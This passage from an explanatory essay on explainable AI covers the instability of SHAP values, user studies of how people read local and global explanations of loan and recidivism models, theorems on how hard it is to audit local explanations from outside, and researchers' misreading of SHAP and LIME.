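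For high-confidence predictions (a predicted probability above 90 per cent or below 10 per cent), the SHAP values varied less in absolute terms, but they were also smaller, so their order could still change.

A lender could fix the random seed so that Alice always received the same letter, but another seed would have given her different reasons that were just as good. Using a much larger background sample reduces the sampling error that causes this variation. With 10,000 applicants instead of 100, the typical error in B's income value falls from 1.25 points to 0.125. If several reasons are still nearly tied, the lender could say so in the letter instead of ranking them.

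### How lay people read explanations

People who receive several local explanations may try to work out how the whole model behaves. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested how well they do this. Participants played private lenders on a loan crowdfunding platform. A random forest trained on 614 loan requests predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven features. Participants saw 16 requests at a time in a spreadsheet-like table. Red marked values that raised the predicted risk and blue marked values that lowered it, with darker shading for larger SHAP values. Participants could also ask for new requests or invent a borrower and see the prediction.

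Forty people recruited through a university mailing list took part with a moderator present, and 107 crowd workers took part online. They repeatedly rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7. A rating of 4 meant they believed they knew how important each feature was relative to the others, and a 7 meant they believed they also understood individual values and interactions.

| Average self-rating after | Moderated group | Online group |
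|---|---|---|
| Seeing only the predictions | not asked | 4.33 |
| Exploring the SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Predicting the model's outputs | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing how well they had done | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The SHAP values made the online group more confident at first, but by the end this group rated its understanding lower than it had before seeing any explanations. On eight questions about what the model would predict, the moderated group got an average of 2.85 right and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 for random guessing. Chromik and colleagues attribute the early confidence to the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand a complex system until they have to explain it. Researchers have since found the same illusion in people using a system that predicts whether someone is over the alcohol limit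 for driving.

Six of the moderated participants thought aloud. They compared rows, looked for unusual colours and generalised from single outliers. One concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, but overlooked the effect of another feature, such as gender. Some assumed that a feature's effect always went in one direction, and called the model illogical when it did not. All six noticed that features interacted, but they often misjudged how much. They understood the explanations of individual cases but struggled to tell how typical those cases were.

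The study is good evidence that local SHAP values leave people overconfident about the whole model. It is weaker evidence that a global explanation would be better, because no group received one. Participants took the prediction test only after seeing the SHAP values, so the study could not measure how much the explanations taught them. Anyone who got fewer than three of the eight answers right would probably lower their self-rating, whatever explanation they had seen.

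Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, did compare the two levels. In 2018 they asked 160 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to judge the fairness of predictions about whether defendants would reoffend. The predictions came from a logistic regression trained on the Florida data behind the COMPAS controversy. Half of the participants saw predictions from a model trained on the original data. The others saw predictions from a version trained on data that the researchers had processed to reduce racial bias. Each participant received one of four kinds of explanation:

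- A global list showed the weight of each feature as a row of plus or minus signs.
- A global summary gave the reoffending rate among people with each characteristic, such as those with more than ten convictions.
- A local explanation listed the changes to this defendant's data that would have reversed the prediction.
- Another local explanation reported what had happened to the most similar people in the training data.

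Each participant rated the fairness of predictions about six defendants. For two of them, changing the defendant's race would have changed the prediction. Participants rated these two predictions as less fair than the other four, and the difference was larger with local explanations. The explanation that listed which changes would have altered the prediction worked best, because it explicitly stated that a defendant of another race would have received a different one.

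A global explanation can miss the people for whom race decided the prediction, because the effect of race is small. In the model trained on the original data, race had a coefficient of 0.177, which is enough to change a probability of 50 per cent to about 54 per cent but not to reverse a prediction far from the boundary. In the test data, race was decisive for only 23 defendants, all very close to the boundary. A person who sees a short row of plus signs next to race would have to work out that this small weight decided the outcome for a few people.

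The local explanation of decisive changes clearly differed from the global list of weights (p = 0.02), but the evidence for its advantage over the global summary was weaker (p = 0.07). The effect also depended on what participants already believed. About a third considered it fair or neutral to use race, and learning that race was decisive did not make a prediction seem less fair to them.

Global explanations, by contrast, further raised the perceived fairness of the predictions among participants who already trusted machine learning. This is worrying if the trust is misplaced, since the same global list accompanied all predictions, whether or not they depended on race. Dodge and colleagues found no matching advantage for global explanations in exposing the bias of the model as a whole, though participants rated predictions from the processed data as fairer.

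Although the experiment used crowd workers rather than defendants, and their fairness ratings may not have been correct, it supports giving affected people a local explanation that names the changes that would have reversed the decision. Someone who saw only the model's general weights would struggle to discover that their race had been decisive.

### Checking explanations from outside

A rejected applicant has to trust that the reasons in the bank's letter are true. Thousands of applicants could pool their letters, or a consumer organisation could collect them, to check whether the bank had made up its reasons, but Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) prove in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* that this can take an enormous number of letters.

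They treat a local explanation as a simple rule together with the region in which the rule is supposed to hold. For a person *x*, let $R_x$ be the region and $g_x$ the rule, while *f* is the model's real yes-or-no decision. An explanation might be that the bank rejects everyone with at least four missed payments and an income of $58,000 or less. Its error is the share of people in the region for whom the rule gives the wrong decision:

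$$L(x)=\Pr\bigl[g_x(X')\neq f(X')\mid X'\in R_x\bigr].$$

The auditor chooses a tolerable error γ, such as 10 per cent, and wants to know what share of all explanations have an error of at least γ. The auditor sees a random sample of people, the decisions about them and the explanations they received, but cannot run the model.

To check a rule, the auditor needs other people in the region where it applies. If the region covers one applicant in 1,000, the rule would apply to an average of 0.5 people per 500 letters, and the auditor would need about 100,000 letters to find 100 such people. If the region covered a tenth of all applicants, 1,000 letters would be enough.

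Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call the share of the population in the smallest region the locality, λ. They prove that for any method of auditing, there are a model and a set of explanations that will defeat it if the auditor has no more than about

$$\frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{\,1-c_1\epsilon}}$$

cases. Here ε is the larger of two margins of error that the auditor is willing to accept, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. With this many cases or fewer, the auditor's estimate will be wrong at least a third of the time. When ε is small, the number is roughly proportional to 1/λ, so making the regions ten times smaller makes the task about ten times larger.

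The hard part of the proof is showing that an auditor can't avoid this by combining weak evidence from many regions, each with only one or two people. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct models for which an auditor learns nothing from a handful of people in a region about whether its rule is accurate. The result describes the worst case, so an auditor might need fewer letters for an ordinary bank's model. But an auditor who doesn't trust the bank can't assume that its model is ordinary.

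A second theorem shows that auditing is possible when regions are large. The auditor uses half of the sample to check the explanations that the other half received. Apart from constants and logarithms, this needs about

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2}+\frac{1}{\lambda\gamma^2\epsilon_1^2}$$

cases, where $\epsilon_1$ is the margin on the tolerable error and $\epsilon_2$ the margin on the final estimate. With γ and $\epsilon_1$ both at 0.1, the second term is 100,000 if each region covers a tenth of the population, and 10 million if each covers a thousandth.

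A simple rule may be accurate only in a very small region. A third theorem uses data on three concentric spheres, and the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite answer on the other two. Each explanation is a linear rule inside a ball. For a point on the outer sphere, the rule either is wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in its ball or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data, where *d* is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one case in a billion. The example is artificial, but Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect similar problems with explanations of images, which usually apply to one picture and hardly any others. They think rules can be checked if they cover large regions of tables with few features. This is also a reason to prefer the rules without past exceptions that some credit researchers propose.

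SHAP values fall outside these theorems because they come with no region or rule, which if anything makes them harder to check. An outsider can confirm that the values in B's letter add up to the gap between B's score and the average, but many invented values would add up to the same gap. In an additive model, two applicants with the same income should have the same SHAP value for income, so applicants who pool their letters could expose a careless fabrication. If the model has interactions, those values can legitimately differ, and the bank can explain away any mismatch.

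An auditor therefore needs to be able to run the model, so that they can create as many test cases as necessary in any region, even one with few real applicants. Accurate rules are still only a minimum requirement, because a bank could choose rules that are true but misleading. An auditor looking for discrimination also needs results for whole groups, which individually plausible letters cannot replace.

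CK's case raised the same difficulty. The Vienna court's expert proposed that the agency disclose the formula, CK's values, and scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. This would have meant disclosing information about other people, and the agency was also claiming a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the agency must give the allegedly protected information to the competent authority or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. Member states cannot exempt all trade secrets as a blanket rule. The ruling lets an official body examine the information behind the explanation, which a group of applicants pooling their letters cannot do, but it doesn't guarantee that the body will have the expertise or the access to run the model.

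### Learning about the world from a model

Researchers often use feature attributions to study customers, patients or markets, with little interest in the model itself. To find out how common this is in business research, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed more than 700 papers from 2018 to 2024 that cited SHAP or LIME, and found 150 that had used one of them to explain a model. In 42 per cent of these, researchers drew conclusions about the data instead of the model. Most of the 150 had appeared in leading journals.

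The papers mainly drew three kinds of conclusions. Some inferred from the sign of a feature's score whether the feature had a positive or negative effect on the outcome. Others inferred that one feature mattered more to the outcome than another, or picked out a few features as the most important. For example, one paper used SHAP to identify what satisfies hotel guests and advised managers to plan their services accordingly.

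Ragodos and colleagues tested all three kinds of inference on simulated data in which the outcome was a linear function of the features, which should have been an easy case. SHAP and LIME often gave the wrong sign, order or top features, even when the features were independent and the model predicted well. The results got worse as the number of features grew.

For SHAP, much of this follows from the comparison with the average, which also gave B's income a negative value even though more income raises the score. If a feature's values are spread symmetrically, even a perfectly calculated SHAP value will have the "wrong" sign for half the population. The simulation is strong evidence against reading one person's SHAP value as the direction of an effect, but it doesn't show that SHAP misdescribes the model. A plot of SHAP values against feature values would have shown the right direction.

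One remedy that Ragodos and colleagues tested undoes this comparison by dividing each SHAP value by the person's distance from the mean on that feature. In a linear model, this recovers the coefficient. For B, it gives −28/3.5 = −8 points per missed payment and −1/−2 = +0.5 points per thousand dollars of income, which are the bank's true weights. The method works less well for people close to the mean, because a small error in the SHAP value becomes a large error in the ratio. In models with interactions, there is no single coefficient to recover. Averaging explanations over several accurate models also helped, but combining SHAP with LIME did not.

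None of the remedies removed the problem. Ragodos and colleagues conclude that researchers should use such explanations to suggest hypotheses and then test them in other ways. That seems right, because choosing the correct level solves only part of the problem. A claim about hotel guests in general needs a global summary, and a researcher who generalises from a few local scores makes the same mistake as Chromik's participants. But even a correct global summary of the model may be wrong about the guests if the model used one of two related features and ignored the other, or learned an association that no manager could exploit.

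### Developers and professional users

Developers need both levels because they ask whether a model relies on sensible features and where it goes wrong. Global rankings are a reasonable starting point for the first question, and the developers Okeson and colleagues interviewed used them this way. But they are a poor way to find errors that affect few people. A developer who saw only the weights of the reoffending model might dismiss race as a minor feature and never find the 23 defendants for whom it was decisive. Changing the recorded race in each case and checking whether the prediction changes would find them, and counting those cases would give a global result built from local checks.

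People with technical training can also misread explanations. Chromik and colleagues cite an earlier study in which data scientists and engineers took the output of interpretability tools at face value and failed to notice problems in the data or the model. In *Making SHAP Rap*, Chromik also notes that experts have difficulty interpreting Shapley plots, and proposes interactive features and written narratives to connect local and global findings. Similarly, some people in the loan experiment wanted groups of comparable cases in which features had consistent effects, which is roughly what regional explanations provide.

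Doctors and loan officers use predictions from models they did not build. According to an older distinction cited by Dodge and colleagues, people may need a general account of a system while they are learning to use it, and reasons for particular outputs once they are using it. A doctor who knows only the general account might not notice that one abnormal blood test accounts for nearly all of a patient's predicted risk. Seeing only the reasons for individual patients, however, would not show the doctor whether the model usually treats that test the same way. Chromik and colleagues caution that doctors and risk managers may reason quite differently from the educated lay people in their experiments, so the results for the loan table may not apply in a hospital.
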